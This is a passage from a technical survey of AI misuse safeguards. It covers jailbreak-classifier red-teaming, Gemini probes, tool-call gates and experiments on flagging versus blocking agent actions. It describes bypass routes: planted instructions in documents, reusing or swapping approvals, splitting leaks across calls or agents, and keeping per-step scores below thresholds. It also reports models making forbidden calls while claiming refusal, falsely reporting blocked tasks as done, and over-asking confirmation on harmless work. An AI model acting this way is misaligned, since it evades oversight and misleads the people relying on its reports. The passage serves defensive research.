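The results for universal jailbreaks are also easy to overstate. In the bounty programme, four attacks on the older pair got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail, and testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours. One such attack succeeded against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and testers found none for either of the later systems. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and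 considerable effort. Testers in the programme may have found none for the newest system partly because they didn't attack it in the same way.

The evidence that the newest system uses less computing power is much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. It uses 3.5% of the computing power of the older pair, and the tests showed no sign that it is easier to break. That may be reason enough for a developer to switch.

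### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for a different problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read the activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash produces while processing the prompt, and the study doesn't cover answers. Its results are still useful here because long texts cause the same difficulty whether a probe reads prompts or answers.

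A simple probe averages its scores over the whole text, so a short harmful request barely changes the result in a long prompt. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens that score −2 and a harmful request of 20 tokens that score 6, the average is still about −1.98. In Kramár and colleagues' study, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in long prompts but only 14% of those in short prompts. Their preferred probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts, even though the team had trained it only on short ones.

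A probe that takes the highest score in a text can also cause false alarms, because a long harmless text has many chances to produce one high score. One such probe flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the preferred probe flagged 1.2%.

Kramár and colleagues also put the probe in a cascade. Their system permits prompts with low enough probe scores, treats those with high enough scores as attacks, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, a high probe score always leads to a second evaluation. Google's arrangement saves more computing power on obvious attacks, but it doesn't correct the probe's errors when the score is wrongly very high or very low.

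Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. Another setting did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense when attacks are rare, but a classifier can have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The preferred probe alone had an overall error of 2.6%, yet it missed 26% of attacks spread over several messages and 42% of those another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 14% and 21% for Flash.

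Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Their results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. Google's probes look for requests about cyberattacks, which closely resemble ordinary security work, whereas Anthropic's look for requests such as how to scale up production of a nerve agent, which few people have an innocent reason to make. Google also measured the share of a fixed set of attacks that its probes missed, while Anthropic counted how often paid testers found a method that worked on most of its questions. Google has since put probes based on this research into live versions of Gemini, so two major developers now use probes in production or have built them for it.

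### What developers run now

OpenAI also screens content with a fast classifier before using one that needs more compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (system cards are the safety reports that developers publish with new models) describe a first classifier that determines whether content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. The second classifier evaluates what the first one passes on. Recognising biology is easier than recognising a disguised weapons request, so the first classifier may be harder to fool than one that looks for harm. The drawback is that the second classifier must also evaluate harmless biology content, such as students' homework.

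Anthropic's more recent documents mainly concern where to set the threshold. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. For cyberattacks, the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks", which means accepting more interruptions of legitimate security work while it works to reduce its classifiers' false positives. The company also reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

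Anthropic varies the safeguards on its most capable model according to who the user is. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 9 November, keeps this arrangement, and organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. A vetted laboratory thus avoids most false positives, but the protection now also depends on the vetting and on keeping outsiders out of the laboratory's account.

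When Fable's classifiers block a request, the system reroutes it to a different model, so the user still gets an answer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests and Claude Opus 5 the biology ones. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with roughly 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those are the only two categories, cybersecurity made up about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

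Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false positives. A count of blocks can't confirm this by itself, because a classifier that misses more attacks also blocks less. Confirming it would require red-teaming both versions with the same testers and questions. The comparison of the four earlier systems also lacked such a test.

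The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. The company first deployed models with classifiers to block biological-weapons content in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The red-teaming figures would not have revealed this gap, because the testers attacked a route on which the classifiers were running.

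Anthropic has also added a check that runs after each answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction that asks Claude to state whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which can also be wrong, and not the share of all misuse caught.

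Self-assessment only flags conversations, as Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* notes, and Anthropic still relies on its real-time safeguards to prevent harm. The assessment begins after the answer is on the user's screen. Its false-positive rate would also be a problem for blocking. A 1% rate means 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 harmless conversations, whereas the probe and classifier stopped about 50 requests in 100,000, including any that were rightly stopped.

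## Checks on tool calls

A tool call does nothing until ordinary software runs it, so the bank can examine the complete call first. A harmful answer, by contrast, can do damage as soon as someone reads it.

### One email through the gate

Suppose the assistant has explained the double charge and now proposes to email the explanation to the customer's accountant. Its call names the email function and gives a recipient, a subject, a body and an attachment. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software that puts a gate between a proposal like this and its execution. A similar gate at the bank could work as follows:

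1. The gate parses the call into a standard form, with an identifier, the tool's name, the arguments and the registered function that the name refers to. If the arguments are malformed or the function doesn't exist, the gate rejects the call and returns an error to the model.
2. It binds the call to the customer's identity, which it takes from her logged-in session and never from anything the model wrote. It also fixes the arguments, so that the rules evaluate exactly what the email function will receive.
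3. It evaluates the rules, using the tool, the arguments and the state of the session.
4. It carries out the verdict. "Allow" sends the email, and "deny" stops it and informs the model. "Ask" shows the customer the recipient and text and waits for her answer. "Hold" keeps the email back until a later check has more information.
5. It records the verdict before the email function runs, and the outcome afterwards.

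The order of the rules can change the verdict. Agentao first applies fixed safety checks and any restrictions for the current task, then the first of the operator's own rules that matches. If the bank lists "allow email to confirmed addresses" above "ask before sending account data", the second rule never applies to email sent to a confirmed address. Metere's system avoids this problem because a single cancel anywhere in the sequence stops the message.

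When no rule matches a call, Agentao asks for confirmation if the tool's settings require it and otherwise allows the call. A new function that has no rule and isn't marked as needing confirmation would therefore run. Following Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse anything not explicitly permitted would be safer. *Agentao* reports no measurements of how well the gate works.

An approval also has to apply to one particular email. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a gate for agents that run commands on a Windows computer. An early version checked only that someone had approved the agent's stated intention, so an attacker could replace the file to be run after the approval was given. Jing changed the gate to check the file's digest (a short fingerprint of its exact contents) against the approved one just before the file runs. The share of attacks blocked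 rose from 61.3% to 90.3% among 31 that altered something after approval or misused an approval. Another early version accepted the same approval twice, so Jing made each approval valid for only one use. The gate also treats an unanswered request as a denial, whereas Tallam's "pause" lets the action continue when time runs out.

Logs can also lose entries when several processes write to them at once. Jing's log lost 9.66% of its entries with two processes and 31.32% with eight. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writing about 4.5 times slower. A bank that runs many assistants at once should test its log under that load, especially if later rules depend on it.

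### Instructions instead of a gate

A simpler approach is to tell the model to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing tested this by giving the same instruction to three models from different developers and having each judge 150 proposed operations five times.

The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the bypass attempts. Requests for approval are counted as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own requests. With a careful human reviewer, the rates could be much lower. But one model never refused anything and treated a bare "please execute this" as authorisation. The other two also asked for confirmation of harmless operations, in 28.0% and 62.7% of their responses.

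The models were also inconsistent. Jing set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero, yet all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. At the bank, the same email might therefore need approval one day but not the next, and a test that runs each case once would miss this.

Jing's gate allowed 9 of 117 bypass attempts (7.7%) and blocked 6 of 54 harmless tasks (11.1%). The models judged a smaller sample, so the comparison is approximate, but the smaller sample is unlikely to explain such a large difference in bypasses.

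The rules only partly explain the 7.7% rate. Without the operating-system sandbox, which restricts what a program can change, the rate was 30.8%. Jing calculated the 7.7% from a model of the sandbox's behaviour. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect. That is almost the same rate, but they weren't the commands the model had predicted.

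### Why structure helps

A rule can check an email's recipient with a simple comparison because the call puts it in a named field with a known format and one meaning. Text commands are harder to check because one file can have several valid names and the same operation can be written in many ways. A gate that searches for forbidden text has to cover every variant, and in Jing's tests such a gate let through 43.6% of the bypass attempts. Jing's alternative is a typed record with an operation from a fixed list, a full file path and arguments of known types. A gate that accepted only these records let through 4 of 18 attempts, but that sample is too small and too different from the text gate's for a fair comparison.

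A tool call can also look more structured than it is. If a function has one argument called "command" and runs whatever that argument contains, the gate still has to analyze an entire program. The bank should give its assistant narrow functions, such as "send one email to one address", though the bank would still need a classifier for the body of the email.

### Taking limits from the customer's request

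A fixed list of confirmed addresses doesn't show what the customer wants today. Her accountant may be on the list even though the customer asked only for an explanation on screen. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) adds a temporary set of limits, called a certificate, derived from the current request. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records involved, the largest permitted effect and an expiry time.

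For the bank's customer, a certificate might allow the model to read her card payments and send one email to her accountant. The gate hides functions that the certificate doesn't cover, such as closing an account, and then checks each proposed call against the certificate's limits. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for an entry of 23.50 and the model proposes 2350. The function is right but the amount is over the certificate's limit, so the gate refuses the call or asks the user to clarify.

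The system writes certificates only from the user's own message. Text in an attachment or a search result can influence what the model proposes, but it has no authority to widen the limits. A certificate can only narrow the assistant's standing permissions, so a call made under an overly broad certificate stays within those permissions but may still exceed what the user asked for.

Zhu and Wang tested this on 34 invented tasks, running each task three times with each of three models. There were 198 trials with hostile or ambiguous tasks and 108 with harmless ones. The gate could deny a call, request clarification, save a draft, calculate the effects first, request confirmation, or execute the call.

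It accepted 40 unsafe drafts in the 198 trials, but no unsafe effect took place. In 24 of the 40 cases, the model asked to create something larger than the user had requested, and the certificate had weak or missing limits. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the model to request a deletion disguised as a creation.

The system also completed none of the 108 harmless tasks, so the absence of unsafe effects is weak evidence of good judgement. It saved usable drafts for 36 of the harmless tasks, but 67 failed because the model produced a malformed call. Zhu and Wang ran no matching test without the certificates, so the result doesn't show how much the certificates contributed. In a separate test with prepared calls, the underlying system completed no unsafe effects even without certificates. The 198 trials also came from only 22 hostile or ambiguous tasks, so they are far from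 independent.

The unsent drafts still matter because they take up a reviewer's time, and the reviewer might approve a convincing one. The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how many of the drafts people would have caught.

Most of the difficulty lies in writing the certificate. In a separate test, the models identified the kind of action correctly for 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact records for only 18% to 58%. When Zhu and Wang rescored the saved results with stricter checks on the limits, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0, but usable drafts for harmless tasks also fell, from 36 to 15. They had written the stricter rules after examining the failures, so the rules might do worse on new attacks. The bank could avoid much of the problem by taking the recipient and amount from a form the customer fills in.

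### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A sequence of tool calls can break a rule even when each call is allowed on its own. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email. Reading the database is harmless, and so are most emails, but a database read followed by an email to an outside address could be a leak. Ordinary access control allows both calls because it checks only who is acting and which function is being called.

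Kaptein and colleagues define a policy that can also use the history. Policy j is a function

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1],

which returns the probability that the proposed action violates the policy. It has four inputs:

- A is the agent's identity, with facts such as its registered purpose and risk class.
- Pᵢ is its path, the sequence of i steps it has completed so far.
- s\* is the action it proposes, including the arguments but not the result, which doesn't exist yet.
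- Σ is information shared across the organisation, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

The function must return the same result for the same inputs, so an auditor can reproduce a decision from the records. Access control is a special case that uses only A and the type of s\*.

One of their example policies covers leaks. It assigns each data source a sensitivity level and tracks the highest level read, σ_max. An external message scores σ_max divided by the highest level on the scale, and everything else scores 0. Suppose the bank's scale runs from 0 to 4 and payment records are at level 3. Looking up a payment record scores 0 because it sends nothing outside, but it raises σ_max to 3. An external email sent before any lookup scores 0. The same email sent after the lookup scores 3/4 = 0.75, so a gate with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it.

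For this policy, the gate needs to store only one number and update it after every lookup, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time. This score lets the bank distinguish a list of branch addresses from a full payment history, unlike the yes-or-no fact that Schneider's monitor stores.

The score is still crude because it measures the sensitivity of what the assistant has read, not the probability that an email is a leak. Once the assistant has looked up the payments, an email about branch opening hours also scores 0.75, and so does the email the customer asked for.

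The bank could ask the customer to approve that email, but approval doesn't lower the score under this policy, so the bank would have to add an exception. Another of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies lets a high-risk agent act externally only if a human approval appears somewhere in its path. As written, the customer's approval of one email would also allow the next one. Jing's single-use approvals, which are tied to the exact content, would prevent this.

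Some sequences involve more than one agent. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial company that must keep its advisers' information about pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads the deal data and then gives a task to a trading agent. Neither agent's own path shows a violation, so the gate needs the shared information in Σ to detect one. In Kaptein and colleagues' software, updates to Σ can arrive late when many agents act at once, so the gate may miss a violation.

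An agent could also learn to keep every step's score below the threshold while the whole sequence reaches a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues consider this unlikely for current agents but expect it to become more plausible for agents with long-term memory and access to their own scores. They suggest simulating the next few steps before permitting the current one, though they don't know how to do this reliably. They also recommend comparing an agent's scores across many runs, because its behaviour can drift even when no single step triggers the gate.

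### Holding effects until they become irreversible

Evidence that an action is harmful sometimes appears only after the agent has proposed it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that follows an online guide and installs a script to run whenever the agent saves a version of its work. Many legitimate guides ask for this, but the script in the example later tries to send a private key to an outsider. A gate that must decide at once has to either block ordinary installations or allow malicious ones.

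KAIROS can defer the decision instead. The agent runs in a virtual machine, and KAIROS checks its file operations and network requests as they leave the machine. It keeps the script in a staging area that only the agent can see and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send the key, a separate rule blocks the request, and KAIROS discards the script before it reaches the real files.

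The system decides each effect as follows:

1. If one of the operator's rules forbids the effect, the system refuses it.
2. If the values that steer the effect come from trusted sources, and its destination is cleared to receive the data, the system releases it.
3. Otherwise it defers the effect to a "decision oracle", which can be a person or a language model. The oracle receives the user's task, the history and the origin of each value, and decides whether to release or refuse.

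For an email, the steering value is the recipient's address. The body is allowed to quote untrusted text, so a summary of the hotel's invoice doesn't count against the email. Suppose the bank trusts addresses that the customer has confirmed, and clears her accountant to receive payment data. KAIROS would then release the email to the accountant without consulting the oracle, but it would consult the oracle about an email to an address that appears only in the invoice. Palumbo and colleagues' rule would stop both emails.

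How long the system can wait depends on the effect:

| Effect | What KAIROS can do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A change to stored files | Apply it to a staged copy, then keep or discard the copy | Saving a letter in the customer's folder |
| An outgoing request whose reply the agent doesn't need | Delay it and give the agent a stand-in reply | Sending the email |
| A request whose reply the agent needs | Decide before it goes out | Fetching the hotel's refund terms from its website |
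| The answer to the user | Nothing, because the system doesn't hold answers | The explanation on the customer's screen |

The third kind limits the method most. A stand-in can report that the mail server has accepted a message, but it can't supply the refund terms. The request can also leak any data in its address.

Later steps may depend on a held effect, so the system groups them with it and releases or discards the whole group. It has to decide before anything in the group becomes visible outside. Discarding the group restores the files but not the agent's memory, because KAIROS treats the agent as a closed box. The agent may still act as if a discarded email had been sent, so the system has to tell it otherwise.

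Hempel and colleagues tested the decisions on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks that use planted text, some of them in a simulated bank. GPT-4.1 served as both the agent and the oracle. They compared KAIROS with a classifier that detects planted instructions and with two other systems, Progent and CaMeL. Progent limits tool calls with rules that a language model derives from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a program before the agent reads any outside text, and restricts how data can flow through the program.

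| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Classifier | 9.5% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

KAIROS completed about two more harmless tasks than the unprotected agent, but that difference is small and each configuration ran only once. The improvement under attack is larger. An agent that obeys planted text often abandons the user's task, and after a refusal KAIROS sends the agent a notice to continue with that task.

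To measure the value of deferring to the oracle, Hempel and colleagues also tested a version of the system that refused every effect the rules didn't release. The attack success rate barely changed, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 42.7%. So the rules provided nearly all the security on this benchmark, and deferring to the oracle let the system complete more harmless tasks. In runs without attacks, the rules released 83% of effects without consulting the oracle. Consulting it for the rest increased the number of tokens the system processed by 17.7%.

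Deferring worked less well on open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, where the agent discovers what it has to do along the way, KAIROS lowered the attack success rate from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% without the defence. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90% of their usefulness, and those that had to continue past two or more kept 62%.

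Adaptive attackers also did better. In AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each attack over six rounds. These attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against KAIROS and 52.4% of the time with no defence. Those that succeeded against KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The earlier request to "follow the hotel's refund instructions" has this weakness. The attacker could learn only whether each attempt succeeded, so an attacker who also knew the oracle's instructions might succeed more often.

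All three benchmarks use simulated tools, which Hempel and colleagues connected to KAIROS through an adapter. The results therefore test the rules and the oracle, but not whether the virtual machine catches every effect. The adapter also supplied the names of the tools and arguments, which the real system would have to infer from files and network traffic. Having to infer them could make the rules less precise and send more decisions to the oracle.

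The system can also miss payment data that the agent has rewritten or encoded, so an email containing it may go out. This is because the system traces data by comparing the values in an outgoing effect with those the agent has read, ignoring only capitalization and spacing. The comparison still improves on the single sensitivity score, since an email about opening hours can pass after a payment lookup. Hempel and colleagues exclude deliberate rewriting from their claims about correct decisions. They guarantee only that nothing leaves the machine without a decision, provided the machine has no other way out.

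### Testing the gate for bypasses

The bank's testers should start by listing every function the assistant can call and confirming that each call produces a verdict in the log. They also need to test scripts that the assistant writes and runs. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a gate may treat an entire script as one step and miss a violation inside it. The testers also need to test different effects of the same function separately. Jing's sandbox blocked writes outside the permitted folder, but it allowed one deletion there because it protected only one of the disk's volumes against deletion.

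Testers should vary the arguments to each function. They can write the same address or file path in different valid forms, leave fields out, supply the wrong type, and go just over a limit. They should also change an approved email before it is sent, then try to reuse the approval. Every version with the same effect should get the same verdict, and the gate should reject anything it can't interpret.

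The bank should test sequences of tool calls as well as single calls, because every single-call test can pass while a leak remains. The basic test is a payment lookup followed by an email to an unconfirmed address. Testers can then add harmless steps between the two calls, split the data over several emails, or save it to a file and read it back later. In the last case, KAIROS can lose track of sensitive data if the agent moves the data to a new file before reading it. The bank should also test the harmless counterparts of these sequences, such as the email to the accountant.

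Another set of tests should split the sequence between two agents, with one reading the payments and the other sending the email. Agentao still checks each tool call the second agent makes. But checking the email also requires information about what the first agent read, and Kaptein and colleagues say nobody has settled how much of one agent's history should pass to another. They recommend passing on at least the highest sensitivity level and any restrictions on who may receive the data. Testers should also have both agents act at nearly the same time, because the shared record may then be out of date.

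Finally, the bank should check what its denials reveal. Zhu and Wang's gate returns specific reasons, such as a call that exceeds the certificate's limits, which help a legitimate program correct its mistake. Like the detailed refusals described earlier, they also help an attacker. The gate has to report to the model that the email wasn't sent, but the model may not need the detailed reason, so the bank could keep that in the log. When testers attack the gate, they should see exactly the messages that a real attacker could obtain, and they should repeat every test that involves a language model's judgement.

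## Experiments that compare flagging with blocking

A flag alone prevents nothing, but experiments can measure how much harm a block prevents when the check misses some violations, whether models attempt fewer forbidden calls when a check might stop them (deterrence), and whether an agent can finish its task after a block. Four studies from 2026 each cover part of this.

### Watching and blocking forbidden calls

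In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) describe the GAP benchmark, which they ran in February 2026. Over 17,420 trials, they tested six models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five simulated tools, backed by records that contained invented personal details. In most trials, the user tried to get restricted data, with or without a jailbreak. In 3,887 control trials, the user made a legitimate request.

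Each scenario ran in three modes:

- **Unmonitored.** No check runs.
- **Observe.** Fixed rules evaluate every tool call and log violations, but the call goes ahead.
- **Enforce.** The same rules block forbidden calls and return a denial to the model. The software also removes any personal details it recognises from tool results.

With a neutral system prompt, observing changed the share of trials with a forbidden attempt by at most 2.7 percentage points for any model, compared with no monitoring. Enforcing changed it by at most 4.5 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

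The result for observing is unsurprising, because the model received the same text in both modes. The result for enforcing is weaker evidence than it looks. Cartagena and Teixeira count a trial as unsafe once the model attempts one forbidden call, and they score the attempt before the block acts, so the trial already counts as unsafe when the model receives its first denial. Until then, an enforced trial differs from an unmonitored one only because some permitted results arrive with details removed. A model that gave up after one denial would therefore get the same score as one that tried ten more times.

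The instructions in all three modes also covered how to respond to a denial, so even the unmonitored models had a hint that a check might exist. A better test of deterrence would count attempts after the first denial, or tell only some of the models about the block in advance. Cartagena and Teixeira leave behaviour after a denial to future work. In their preliminary observations, some models stop, others keep trying through different tools, and in extreme cases a model reports that it completed a task the software had blocked.

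The study was also too small to detect modest effects. Each comparison used about 252 trials per mode for each model. If 30% of trials are safe in both modes, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 252) ≈ 0.041,

or 4.1 points. For an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times as large, or 11 points. Cartagena and Teixeira give a range of 10 to 13 points. The study would probably have missed a 5-point drop in forbidden attempts.

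Telling GPT-5.2 in the system prompt to verify that each action was authorised raised the share of trials without a forbidden attempt from 31% to 73%, mostly because the model used tools less. The share of trials with no tool call rose from 22% to 67%. Among trials with at least one call, the share without a forbidden attempt rose only from 11% to 15%. Making no call is a good response to a jailbreak, but these results don't show that the instruction helped the model choose between permitted and forbidden calls.

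Knowing about a check could even encourage a model to attempt forbidden actions. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak in its written reasoning but still requested production passwords, citing the tools' own access controls. The trial was in enforce mode, so the software blocked the requests. This is a single transcript, but the same requests would have exposed the passwords in a system without a working block.

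The model's refusals are unreliable as flags. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 trials, but it had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). A monitor that reads only the bank assistant's answers could therefore record a refusal after the assistant has sent the email.

### Leaks and false alarms under enforcement

Cartagena and Teixeira counted a leak when the model attempted a forbidden call and its reply contained planted personal details. With the neutral system prompt, enforcement lowered the leak rate for all six models, from a 6-point reduction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a 31-point reduction for GLM-4.7, and these reductions were statistically significant. With the prompt that stressed safety, the models leaked less even without enforcement, so the reductions were only 2 to 13 points and some were not significant.

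Many leaks remained under enforcement. GLM-4.7 leaked in 57% of trials on average across the three modes. If it leaked equally often in the unmonitored and observe modes, a 31-point drop implies a leak rate of about 67% in those modes and 36% under enforcement. If the blocks worked as designed, the details that still leaked must have reached the replies by another route, such as a permitted call whose results the software failed to clean.

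The benchmark also can't show how much of the reduction came from blocking, because enforce mode both blocked calls and removed personal details from results. A fourth mode that only blocked calls would have separated the two effects. Cartagena wrote both the enforcement software and the benchmark, so an independent test would be useful.

The rules also reacted to 147 of the 3,887 legitimate trials, or 3.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 92 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for none. In one DeepSeek trial, the user asked for a single setting. The model read it, then requested the entire configuration, which could contain secrets. The benchmark counts this as a false positive because the user's request was harmless, but a company might well want to block the second call.

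### Turning a flag into a stop

The GAP benchmark's rules are deterministic, whereas many agents rely on a language model to review their plans. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, studied agents that work in a loop:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. The same model reviews the plan and may flag it as unsafe.
3. The controlling software records the flag and asks the model to revise the plan, whatever the review concluded.

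Wang left the reviewer unchanged and added a switch that ends the run when the reviewer raises a flag. In each test, an attacker had inserted a hostile step into the plan.

Turning on the switch lowered the attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.8% in a pooled set of commercial and freely downloadable models. On tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, which Hempel and colleagues also used, the rate fell from 56.2% to 15.4%. Wang found no built-in setting that stops a run on a safety flag in AutoGen or LangChain, two popular agent frameworks, and then built simulations of both. The switch lowered the rate from 74% to 24% in the AutoGen simulation and from 83% to 31% in the LangChain simulation. If a developer adds only a reviewer to these frameworks, the system therefore has the gap described in the ISACA article, in which it detects a problem but carries on.

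Grok-4 accounted for most of the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo. With the switch on, it carried out 47.3% of attacks, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 together. Wang attributes this to reviews that the software could not parse. When a review was unreadable, the switch failed open and let the run continue. The software recorded no flag in 87% of Grok-4's AgentDojo runs with the switch on, compared with 34% on Wang's own tasks. But the record would look the same if the model had read the hostile plan and judged it safe, so the missing flags don't show how many reviews were unreadable.

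Wang also trained a small language model to decide whether to stop after an unclear review. On artificial reviews with hedged, contradictory or malformed verdicts, keyword rules let 15.0% of attacks through. The small model let 2.63% through before training and 0.71% after. But for one type of unclear review, the trained model also stopped every harmless task.

### How far the drop can be trusted

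Wang recorded every stopped run as a failed attack, regardless of what the plan contained. This is reasonable for measuring harm, but the attack success rate then needs a false-positive rate beside it. The switch stopped 4 of 250 harmless runs (1.6%), each time because the plan contained cautious wording, such as a reminder to check the user's permission. Stopping an attacked run also abandons the user's legitimate request, and the attack success rate doesn't count that loss.

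Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the attacks in the other runs had succeeded. Both were also among the models tested. On a sample of 50, their judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate for judging whether a specific hostile goal appears in a plan. Judging errors could affect the 48.3% figure more than the 10.8% figure, because fewer runs needed judging when the switch was on. Wang, the only author, promises to release the code and data once a venue accepts the paper, so independent checks may have to wait until then.

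The attacker in these tests could write directly into the agent's plan, which someone who only uploads an invoice can't do. When the hostile text arrived through tool results instead, it succeeded in 2 of 110 runs with the switch off and 1 of 111 with it on, so the experiment gives almost no evidence of how much the switch would help against a planted invoice. Planted text can succeed more often than this. In Hempel and colleagues' tests, it succeeded 47.0% of the time against the unprotected agent.

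The switch can't help with an attack that the review misses. Wang's best defence combined the switch with a comparison between the current plan and a clean one, and only 1.1% of fixed attacks succeeded against it. When the attacker could try eight variants, 56% to 60% of attacks evaded it, depending on the type of attack.

### Testing the formula

Wang gives a formula for the effect of ignoring flags. Let d be the probability that the review detects an attack, and e the probability that the software then stops the run. Wang's bound is

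attack success rate ≥ 1 − d × e.

Wang estimates d at about 0.71. If the software ignores every flag, e is 0 and the bound predicts that all attacks succeed, but only 48.3% did. If the software acts on every flag, e is 1 and at least 29% should succeed, but only 10.8% did. Both results fall below the bound, although Wang's paper presents the second as confirming it.

Wang explains the first result by saying that agents occasionally stop by themselves, which makes e small but not zero. But to get a success rate of 48.3% with d = 0.71, e would have to be

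(1 − 0.483) / 0.71 ≈ 0.73,

which is not small.

The bound is too high because it counts every attack that nobody stops as a success, even though the model may drop the hostile step or fail to carry it out. The bound also covers only one review, whereas the agents could go through several. An attack that has to pass three independent reviews, each with a 71% chance of stopping it, gets through 0.29³, or 2.4%, of the time.

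A simple correction is to add a factor s, the probability that an attack succeeds when nothing intervenes:

attack success rate = s × (1 − d × e).

With the switch off, e is 0, so s is 0.483. With it on, 0.108 = 0.483 × (1 − d × e), which gives

d × e = 1 − 0.108 / 0.483 ≈ 0.78.

Here d and e apply to a whole run rather than a single review. The switch stopped about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With about 200 runs in each group, the 95% interval is roughly 66% to 85% if the runs are independent.

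The calculation can't separate detection from enforcement. The review might flag 78% of these attacks and the software act on every flag, or the review might flag 90% and the software manage to read 87% of the flags. The same calculation for Wang's other tests gives very different joint values:

| Test | Success with flags ignored | Success with the switch on | Implied d × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled set of models | 48.3% | 10.8% | 0.78 |
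| Larger set of 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% | 0.91 |
| AgentDojo, three models | 56.2% | 15.4% | 0.73 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.3% | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| AgentDojo, Grok-4 | 76.8% | 47.3% | 0.38 |

Wang's most useful conclusion still holds under the corrected formula. Raising d by 0.1 lowers the attack success rate by s × e × 0.1, which is zero if nobody acts on the flags (e = 0). With s = 0.483 and e = 1, the same increase would prevent about 5 successful attacks in every 100.

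### Letting the agent continue after a block

Wang's switch ends the run, but a gate can also block one call and let the agent try something else. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared these approaches using rules about the order, number and arguments of tool calls. At the bank, such a rule might require the assistant to look up the confirmed addresses before it sends an email. Seven models worked through multi-step procedures in three settings, with 360 runs per model in each:

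- **Baseline.** The agent runs to the end, and the software only scores the result.
- **Block-and-warn.** The software blocks a call that breaks a rule and sends the model a warning. If the model immediately repeats exactly the same call, the software lets it through.
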